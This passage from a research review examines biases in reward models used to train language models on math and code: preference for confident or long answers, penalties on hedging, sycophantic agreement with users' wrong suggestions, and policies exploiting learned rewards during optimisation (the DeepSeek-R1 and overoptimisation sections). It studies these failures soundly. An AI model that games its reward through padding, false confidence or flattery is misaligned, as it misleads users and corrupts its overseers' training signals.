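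Leng and colleagues then trained one of the reward models further, on pairs of responses that differed only in their confidence number. The new loss favoured high numbers on preferred responses and low numbers on rejected ones. Before this training, the model gave the higher number a better score on 94% of the rejected responses in RewardBench. Afterwards it did so on 38% of the rejected responses and 64% of the preferred ones. Its accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed, from 83% to 82%. The model could evidently distinguish better responses from worse ones to some degree, but before the training this ability had little effect on how it scored confidence numbers.

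To test how this affects a policy, the researchers trained Llama3-8B with each version of the reward model, using some prompts that asked for a confidence rating. With the original version, Llama3-8B solved 74.3% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 25.5 percentage points. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as expected if the model gave full confidence ratings nearly every time. With the retrained version, the gap fell to 19.1 points and accuracy rose to 77.0%. But Llama3-8B had been almost as confident on these problems before any reinforcement learning, when it solved only 54.8% of them and the gap was 43.7 points. The reward model's bias therefore can't be the only source of Llama3-8B's overconfidence in math.

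### Hedged answers in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more recent reward models penalise answers that express doubt. It compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on about 27,000 questions from four sets: general knowledge (PlausibleQA), academic subjects (MMLU), mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench) and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Four of the five reward models were near the top of the public rankings, and one of them led RewardBench 2. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network.

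The researchers assumed that a reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and both above any wrong answer. Of two wrong answers, it should score the hedged one higher, because the hedge at least warns the user.

On average, the models chose the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't. The table's first column gives this drop for each model, averaged over the four sets. The next two columns cover only the math problems.

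| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Math: hedged correct beats direct wrong | Math: hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Correlation between confidence label and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 32.0% | 26.7% | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 25.4% | 1.8% | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 47.1% | 3.3% | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 35.1% | 5.6% | 0.271 |
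| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 26.5% | 0.7% | 0.350 |

On math, every model ranked a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly because it was already low, not because the model is good. It chose the best of four responses in RewardBench 2 only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

All five models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. A simple preference for longer responses can't easily explain the general pattern, because the hedge makes an answer seven words longer. However, the test uses one-sentence answers, and a phrase of doubt may matter less in a full page of working.

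A preference for directness would be reasonable if it depended on how well the reward model could judge the question. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions where each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those where it ranked them wrongly. On math, the four newer models preferred the direct form of the correct answer at least 99% of the time in both groups, so their preference hardly depended on whether they could identify the right answer.

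The researchers then found the direction in the network's last internal state that separates hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it before calculating the score. The average loss of accuracy almost disappeared. On math, the newer models now preferred the direct correct answer in 60–74% of the questions they had ranked correctly and in 45–61% of those they had ranked wrongly. As in the experiment with confidence numbers, a strong reaction to the wording had hidden some information about the answer's quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

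The correlations in the table's last column come from a separate test. Fein and colleagues first checked whether a reward model scored the correct answer highest among the options. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to that correct answer and noted which version scored highest. A useful reward model should prefer "high" mostly on questions where it can identify the right answer, and "low" where it can't. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the preferred confidence level tracks whether the model scored the correct answer highest in the first step.

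The best baseline value, 0.350, is modest. In a simpler test with only two labels, a model that ranked half the questions correctly would reach a correlation of about 0.35 if it preferred "high" on 80% of the questions it ranked correctly and on 46% of the others. DeBERTa's value of 0.001 means that its preferred label carried practically no information about whether its ranking was right. The test measures whether a model's preferred label varies with its own ability to judge the question. It doesn't measure how often an answer labelled "high" is correct, because the label was always attached to the correct answer.

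Reward models can also favour agreement with the user over correctness. In a further experiment, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. On questions they had ranked correctly without the suggestion, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Better checking alone might not remove the problem, because the models could already identify the right answers to these questions.

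### Do models that grade single steps avoid the problem?

Process reward models appear to have two advantages on math. They examine a solution in smaller parts, and they are trained on labels of correctness instead of preference. For the dataset PRM800K, people labelled 800,000 steps as correct or not. For Math-Shepherd, a program labelled 400,000 steps by estimating how likely each was to lead to the right answer. A process reward model of this type compares the evidence for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step and returns a score between 0 and 1.

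Checking a solution in smaller parts helps catch an arithmetic slip, because the slip occurs in one step. It helps less with solution B, where no single step looks wrong unless it is compared with the question.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that step scores also depend on length. They lengthened each step of existing solutions, either by repeating it or by instructing a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to reword it at greater length and keep any mistakes. They checked 300 of the reworded sentences by hand and found that 95.3% had kept their meaning. The longer steps consistently scored higher than the originals. The paper shows this shift only as a plot, so its average size is unknown, but the design is strong because it compares each step with a longer version of itself. Repetition is especially informative because it can't improve the reasoning.

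They also used several process reward models for best-of-16 selection. The 16 candidates for each question were eight original solutions and a lengthened version of each. Each candidate received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows the results for solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school math problems.

| Process reward model | MATH500: average length chosen | MATH500: correct | GSM-Plus: average length chosen | GSM-Plus: correct |
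|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 556 | 44.8% | 325 | 71.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 459 | 46.4% | 269 | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 595 | 45.0% | 284 | 73.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 547 | 49.0% | 308 | 73.5% |

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose solutions that were 30% longer than those chosen by Math-Shepherd, but it was slightly less accurate. The models therefore differ in how much they favour length, and choosing longer solutions had no clear benefit. The table omits the average length of all sixteen candidates, so we can't tell how far each model's choices differ from random ones. But a corrected version of the model trained on PRM800K chose solutions with an average length of 313 on MATH500 without losing accuracy. Much of the extra length was therefore unnecessary.

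A preference for longer steps lowers accuracy only when it makes a wrong solution outscore a right one. Suppose the lowest step score is 0.60 in a short correct solution and 0.55 in an incorrect one. If rewriting the incorrect solution at greater length raises every step's score by 0.10, its lowest score becomes 0.65, and best-of-N returns the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues did not count how often this happened. Half of their candidates were also artificially long, so a preference for length could affect the choice more often than it would in an ordinary set of samples.

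*EST-PRM* (2026) tested process reward models by changing the structure of solutions without affecting their correctness, for example by reordering steps that don't depend on each other. Scores were highly sensitive to these changes, and different models failed in different ways. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two process reward models reliably ignored changes of style but did not consistently detect faulty logic or solutions to a different question. The indifference to style seems to conflict with the higher scores that *CoLD* found for longer steps, but both findings may hold, because rewording a step without making it much longer would not reveal a preference for length.

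## How often do reward models rank a wrong answer above a correct one because of length?

In 2024, the leading reward model on the RM-Bench benchmark ranked longer wrong math solutions above shorter correct ones in about 72% of comparisons. Some newer models make this mistake much less often. In another test, though, these models show the opposite bias and are more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer is long. How often a model makes either error depends heavily on its training data. Both tests also vary other things besides length.

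### How RM-Bench works

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, includes 529 math problems from the MATH test set. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o solve each problem several times, checked the results against the known answer, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They dropped any problem that GPT-4o always solved or never solved. Because GPT-4o wrote both solutions, a reward model can't identify the correct one by detecting which came from a stronger model.

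One problem is to find the domain of tan(arccos(x²)), the values of x for which the expression is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x = 0, so the correct solution excludes 0. The incorrect solution includes the fact that arccos(0) = π/2 but then excludes x² = 1 instead. Its layout and most of its steps resemble those of the correct solution.

Each solution comes in three styles. GPT-4o wrote a detailed original with Markdown formatting, removed the formatting to make a plain-text version, then summarised that version to make a short one. The correct solutions average 319 tokens in the short style, 500 in plain text and 720 with Markdown, and the incorrect ones average 321, 504 and 720. Length therefore gives almost no clue to correctness when both solutions have the same style.

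Pairing every version of the correct solution with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per problem, or 4,761 in all. That is also the number in *RM-OPD* (2026), which still uses the benchmark. The comparisons fall into three groups:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed, plain | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
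| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model's score in each group is the percentage of comparisons in which it ranks the correct solution higher. A model that always ranked the more elaborate style higher would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Solutions A and B to the pen problem would form a Hard comparison, because the correct one is short and the wrong one is long.

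### The 2024 results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score across RM-Bench's four domains (chat, code, math and safety). On math, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 65.9% on Normal and 28.4% on Hard. Guessing would score 50% on each.

The Normal score helps show how much of the error in the Hard score comes from style. When the styles matched, the model ranked the wrong solution higher in 34% of comparisons. When the wrong solution had the more elaborate style, this rose to 72%. The difference in style therefore added about 38 percentage points of errors, and the other 34 points reflect a failure to recognise the correct answer even when the styles match.

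The table shows math scores for this model and five others from the same study. The two Tulu models each have 13 billion parameters and differ in the preference data used to train them.

| Reward model | Math Easy | Math Normal | Math Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 73.1% | 64.2% | 48.3% |
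| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Tulu 2.5, Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
| Tulu 2.5, Nectar dataset | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |

Of the 36 models with published math scores, 26 scored below 50% on Hard. But seven scored higher on Hard than on Easy, which means they tended to prefer the shorter, plainer solution.

The Tulu models are the clearest example of this difference. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained the two on similar amounts of data, so they most likely prefer opposite styles because of the kind of data. Neither could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the styles matched. The model trained on Nectar still scored 63.6% on Hard because the correct solution in a Hard comparison is always the shorter one. A high Hard score is good evidence only if the Normal score is also high, as it was for InternLM2-7B-Reward.

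### What changed in newer models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduce the second series of Skywork reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and blame the weaknesses of earlier open models mainly on the preference data used to train them. They collected 40 million preference pairs and trained the new models on 26 million of them. People checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, using a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run code and see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the checked ones as examples. For the rest, the researchers kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models trained on the earlier data, and had language models judge many of the disputed ones.

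A small trial suggests that the checking helped. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels made with the full protocol and its tools, on a similar set of pairs, raised it to 74.2. This fits the earlier two-cue calculation, in which more accurate labels increase the weight of correctness relative to length. However, the benchmark covers much more than math, and the trial did not measure length bias separately.

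Other researchers have continued to train reward models on smaller datasets. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) used HelpSteer3, a collection of about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues used the older Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs. The table compares the standard versions of their models with the second Skywork series, using scores averaged across all four domains of RM-Bench.

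| Base model | Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | Older Skywork collection | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | HelpSteer3 | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Skywork-V2 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Skywork-V2 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Skywork-V2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Skywork-V2, extended | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

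The extended data add pairs that the selection process had discarded, with their labels reversed.

The two rows for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters are the most informative. Both reward models started from the same language model, but the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 34.8% on Hard and the one trained on the Skywork-V2 data scored 70.1%. A newer base model evidently doesn't remove the bias. The gap could come from the quality of the data, its quantity, or the training method, since Miao and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights. They also found that averaging the network's internal states over the whole text, instead of using only the last one, raised the Hard score from 34.8% to 43.6%.

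Model size also affects accuracy. The smallest Skywork-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the same training data as the larger ones but scored only slightly above chance on Hard.

### What the overall scores imply for math

A score averaged over four domains can hide a poor result on math. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the older Skywork collection scored 42.4% on Hard overall. On math alone, it scored 88.7% on Easy, 60.6% on Normal and 21.4% on Hard. Safety was the main reason its overall Hard score was higher, because a harmful answer and a refusal differ so much that style rarely changes the ranking. On harmful prompts, the model scored 96.9% on Hard.

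The best newer models have overall scores high enough to calculate a minimum for math, because RM-Bench's standard overall score weights its four domains equally. If the extended Llama model averages 93.5% on Hard, its four domain scores add up to 374 points. The other three domains can contribute at most 300, so it must score at least 74% on Math Hard. The same calculation gives at least 46% for the ordinary Llama version and no useful minimum for the Qwen3 models. The true scores are probably much higher, since a model is unlikely to be perfect in the other domains.

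Generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving their verdict, can also do well, but not all of them do. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that one called BR-RM-Qwen-8B averages 94.1% on math across Easy, Normal and Hard. Even with perfect scores on Easy and Normal, it must have scored at least 82.3% on Hard to reach that average. A larger generative model, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, averaged 80.2% on math, so its Hard score could be as low as 40.6%.

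A reward model can score better on Hard because style influences it less, or because it recognises correct answers better and so style outweighs correctness less often. Comparing the drop in log-odds from Normal to Hard helps to separate the two. The original Skywork Llama model's overall score fell from 74.7% to 46.6%, a drop of 1.22 in log-odds. The ordinary Skywork-V2 version's score fell from 95.0% to 86.5%, a drop of 1.09. By this measure, style influenced the newer model almost as much as the older one, and most of the newer model's gain came from recognising correct answers better.

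The Qwen3 models improved in both respects. The drop was 1.67 for the version trained on HelpSteer3 and 0.94 for the Skywork-V2 version. These figures are rough because they combine domains with very different accuracies.

Other benchmarks suggest that the second Skywork series recognises correct answers better than the first. On the math questions of RewardBench 2, the first Skywork Llama model was right 62.8% of the time and the ordinary Skywork-V2 version 77.6%. On the math pairs of JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the Skywork-V2 version scored 89.3%, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Neither benchmark deliberately varies length, so a high score doesn't rule out a length bias.

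An average over Easy, Normal and Hard can rise while the bias gets worse. When Miao and colleagues applied their own method to a reward model built on Phi-3.5-mini, its overall RM-Bench score rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but its Hard score fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. Scores for the same model also vary between studies, so small differences between studies mean little. For InternLM2-20B-Reward, the original RM-Bench study reports 50.7% on Hard, whereas Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 62.8%.

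### When a correct answer is longer

Fein and colleagues ran a different test on the five reward models from their experiments with hedged answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, then picked a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then told the same language model to rewrite each correct solution by adding explanation and context, making the text at least two to three times longer and keeping the answer. The rewritten solutions averaged 477 words.

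Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both versions of the correct one. In the pen problem, it would compare a wrong answer of ordinary length with solution A and with a much longer version of solution A. If length had no effect, the model would rank the correct solution higher equally often in both comparisons.

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. A small language model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems, and the researchers measured the correlation between length and reward among the solutions to each problem.

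| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Change in points | Length–reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.022 |

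DeBERTa, the older model, shows the usual preference for length. It did no better than guessing when the correct solution was of ordinary length, but chose that solution 83.7% of the time when it was long. Both versions gave the same answer, so the increase doesn't mean the model judged the math better.

The four newer models overcorrect for length and are biased against longer correct answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution 18.8% of the time when the correct one was of ordinary length and 43.8% of the time when it was long. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the most accurate at ordinary length, but its error rate rose from 15.1% to 29.0% when the correct solution was long.

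Some of the drop may be reasonable. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the long versions, and the paper doesn't mention checking them for new mistakes. Readers may also dislike padding, as the human judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, but that doesn't justify ranking a wrong answer above a correct one. Fein and colleagues also restored much of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models by removing a length-related direction from the models' internal states.

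The correlations show that these models do not consistently score longer responses lower. Among ordinary GSM8K solutions, reward was almost unrelated to length for all four newer models. Their scores may fall only when a solution is unusually long or has a lot of unnecessary explanation. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general user instructions, the three Skywork models tended to score longer responses slightly higher, with correlations between 0.065 and 0.134. AllenAI-Llama-8B tended to score them slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.061.

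### What each test can show

Only RM-Bench directly measures how often a long wrong answer beats a short correct one. The GSM8K test has no long version of the wrong answer, so it can't show how often one would win. DeBERTa strongly prefers long correct solutions, so length would probably help wrong solutions too. For the newer models, the test shows only that lengthening a correct answer can make it lose.

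RM-Bench doesn't separate errors caused by length from errors caused by other differences between the solutions. The short solutions are summaries, so they may omit working that would help a reward model identify the correct answer. The most detailed solutions also have headings and lists. The plain-text math solutions are about 30% shorter than the Markdown versions, although the two were supposed to differ only in formatting.

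Length alone is unlikely to explain why the first Skywork Llama model scored about as low on Hard for code (30.7%) as for math (28.4%). The correct programs average 503 tokens in the short style and 664 with Markdown, a difference of about a third, whereas the longest math solutions are more than twice as long as the shortest.

Three of the Skywork-V2 models have scores on both RM-Bench and GSM8K. On RM-Bench, all three did best when the correct response had the more elaborate style and worst when the wrong response had it, but on GSM8K they did worse when the correct response was longer. Different tasks may explain part of this contrast, because the RM-Bench scores cover all four domains, not only math.

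The content of the extra text could also explain the difference between the two results. The longer solutions in RM-Bench contain working that the summaries may lack. In the GSM8K test, a solution of about 171 words already has room for its working, and the rewrite adds more explanation. A reward model that rewards working but penalises padding would score the longer version higher in RM-Bench and the shorter one higher in the GSM8K test.

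Rewriting itself could also explain these results. In RM-Bench, the longest version is the original and the shorter ones are rewrites, while in the GSM8K test the original is the shorter version. A reward model that preferred original text to rewrites would produce both results even if length had no effect on its scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rewrites. The reward models they tested still tended to prefer the longer one, so at least some reward models do prefer longer text.

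### Which models have which bias?

A reward model's release date is a poor guide to its score on Math Hard. Wang and colleagues trained their Gemma model two years after the original Skywork Llama model, but it scored even lower, at 21.4%. InternLM2-7B-Reward had already scored 67.0% in 2024. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, its developers used 2.4 million unpublished preference pairs.

Reward models trained on ordinary public preference data, including new models trained on old datasets, are the most likely to strongly prefer longer, more elaborate solutions. On math, several of them choose the wrong solution in 70% or more of Hard comparisons. Models trained on large, carefully selected datasets are much less likely to make this error, at least when they have several billion parameters. For smaller models trained on such datasets, the overall scores don't show how often they still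 prefer long, wrong math solutions.

The evidence of overcorrection is narrower, covering four models from two developers, one set of grade-school problems and one way of lengthening solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute the overcorrection to training data selected to remove the preference for verbosity. They may be right, but the Skywork-V2 data was selected mainly for accurate labels, so its selection doesn't clearly explain why those models penalise long correct solutions.

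## What happens when such a reward selects or trains a model on math and code?

Selection and training both favour the responses with the highest scores, so they can turn a reward model's occasional errors into frequent ones. In early training runs with learned rewards, responses grew much longer, and little of the gain in reward came from anything else. In a more recent experiment, a policy trained on math problems with a reward model did almost as well as one trained with a verifier. The outcome depends on whether length can outweigh correctness in the reward model's scores for the responses the policy writes.

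### How selection and training magnify a length bonus

Suppose again that correctness adds 1 point to a solution of the pen problem and a fully worked layout adds 3. The short correct solution A then scores 1 and the long wrong solution B scores 3. A policy that produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time is right 80% of the time when sampled once. Best-of-4 selection picks B if it appears in any of the four samples, so it returns A only if all four are A, which happens in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. With 16 samples, this falls to 2.8%.

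Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. As before, the ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so with β = 0.5 it gives the right answer only 6.8% of the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore train different policies.

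Most policies can also write a long correct solution, such as solution C, a fully worked answer that arrives at $27 and scores 4. The table shows how often the final answer is correct for the policy above and for one that writes A in 78% of samples, B in 19.5% and C in 2.5%.

| Method | Policy writes only A and B | Policy also writes C |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, no selection | 80.0% | 80.5% |
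| Best of 4 | 41.0% | 46.6% |
| Best of 16 | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| Best of 64 | below 0.1% | 80.2% |
| Ideal trained policy, β = 1 | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| Ideal trained policy, β = 0.5 | 6.8% | 50.5% |
| Ideal trained policy, β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 87.5% |

When the policy can write C, accuracy falls and then recovers as selection gets stronger. Mild selection mostly picks B because B is more common, while stronger selection picks C because C scores highest. Accuracy doesn't recover on problems where the policy can't write a long correct solution, which are likely to be the hard ones. The recovery also depends on length having a ceiling, because if the reward kept rising with length, an even longer wrong solution could outscore C.

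If the layout had added only 0.9 points, A would have outscored B, and best-of-N would have returned a correct solution whenever the samples included one. A bonus of any size does not reduce the ideal policy's accuracy if long solutions are right as often as short ones, because it raises the probability of right and wrong answers by the same factor. In practice, though, wrong solutions tend to be longer. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K, a model's wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before training and its correct ones 212. Harder problems probably explain part of that gap, since they lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes.

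### Early training runs on open-ended questions

Singhal and colleagues used their three reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Responses became longer in all three cases. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Any increase not explained by gains within the groups came from a shift towards longer responses.

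They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, with the highest reward at a chosen target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared responses from both kinds of training with responses from the starting model.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate after training with reward model | Win rate after training on length alone |
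|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, which is still low. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

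The simulated annotators may favour long responses, but this can't fully explain the success of the length formula. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training on length alone produced responses that were shorter, at 118 tokens on average, but won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

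These runs show that training makes responses longer when length is an easy way to raise the score, but not how this affects accuracy, because none of the three datasets consists of problems with a checkable answer.

### When more optimisation makes responses worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score served as the true reward.

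The true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They describe the change in true reward with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to each setting:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d).

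For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence itself is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 samples to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

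Random errors in the scores would not explain the fall on their own. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Selecting higher-scoring responses would still improve quality on average, but by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently among the highest-scoring responses. A length bonus could have this effect. Longer responses may have been somewhat better within the range of lengths that labellers saw, but a policy in training can produce responses much longer than that.

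Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the true reward at a given distance, although the researchers caution this may depend on their settings.

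*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these policies' win rates well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The effect of dataset size remains less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but found no explicit law for its effect.

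None of these curves shows how far one can optimise against a reward model on math. Gao and colleagues used another model's score for following general instructions as the true reward, and correctness on math may peak earlier, later or not at all.

### Why developers moved to verifiers

*Tülu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with a verifier in place of the reward model. This training improved results on tasks such as GSM8K, while performance on other tasks held steady.

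*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using verifiers for math and code, with a separate reward for format. Its developers avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, including those that score single steps, because they had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process.

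DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training for this long gives a policy many opportunities to find errors in a learned reward.

For general requests, which had no verifier, the DeepSeek team did use a reward model for helpfulness. They trained it on 66,000 preference pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. It scored the final summary that the user sees, not the reasoning before it. In the last training stage, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because more steps could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

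The paper supports this concern with a single plot, in which the helpfulness reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. This is direct evidence that optimising a preference reward can damage performance on a verifiable task. However, the paper doesn't identify which features of the responses the policy exploited, so length may have played a part, but this hasn't been shown.

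The short period of preference training did no visible harm. During the last stage, which mixed verifiers and reward models, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, accuracy on AIME 2024 from 78.1% to 79.8%, and the Codeforces rating from 1746 to 2029. Verifiers still supplied the reward for math and code throughout this stage, so the result shows that the two kinds of reward can be used together, but not that the reward model could have replaced the verifiers. *Where and What to Reward?* notes that production pipelines often combine the two.

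### A reward model that almost matched a verifier

The strongest evidence against the need for a verifier comes from a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 problems from the MATH training set. One run used a verifier. Another used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference reward model that was not given the reference answers and comes from a series that did well on RM-Bench. Everything else was the same in these two runs, including the order of the problems. A third run used the reward model on 5,000 general chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics.

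| Test | Starting model | Verifier, math prompts | Reward model, math prompts | Reward model, chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 41.3% | 38.8% | 43.6% |
| Minerva Math | 35.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| MBPP (code) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 57.6% | 56.4% |

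Training with the reward model raised the MATH500 score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 points for training with the verifier. The 1-point difference is within the noise, since two runs of another configuration with different random seeds differed by up to 2.1 points on the tests in the table. Training with the verifier gave better results on AIME and MBPP. On OlympiadBench, training on math with the reward model brought no improvement, although training on chat prompts with the same reward model brought the largest improvement.

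Results with other policies are mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, MATH500 accuracy rose from 68.4% to 82.4% with the verifier and to 79.8% with the reward model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose from 43.6% to 46.8% with the verifier and to 47.8% with the reward model. A modest advantage for the verifier on harder problems is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

The reward model also did not cause runaway growth in response length. On MATH500, the median response of every trained 4-billion-parameter model had between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the starting model's 466. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the model that trained on math with the reward model wrote shorter responses than the starting model, with a median of 400 tokens against 668. Only the model trained entirely on chat prompts wrote longer ones, with a median of 729.

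The researchers suggest that a strong preference reward model may have learned to recognise correctness and good reasoning. The Skywork model's strong results on RM-Bench support this explanation, as does the near-zero correlation that Fein and colleagues found between its scores and the length of GSM8K solutions. If so, the layout bonus in the pen problem would be small and the correctness bonus large, so training would favour the right answers.

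The conditions of the experiment may also have helped. Each run lasted only 60 iterations, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the policy could write no more than 3,072 tokens per response. The policy already solved 71.6% of the MATH500 test set, so it could find correct solutions to many of the MATH training problems, as in the table's column with solution C. The KL penalty doesn't explain the result, because the researchers set it to zero.

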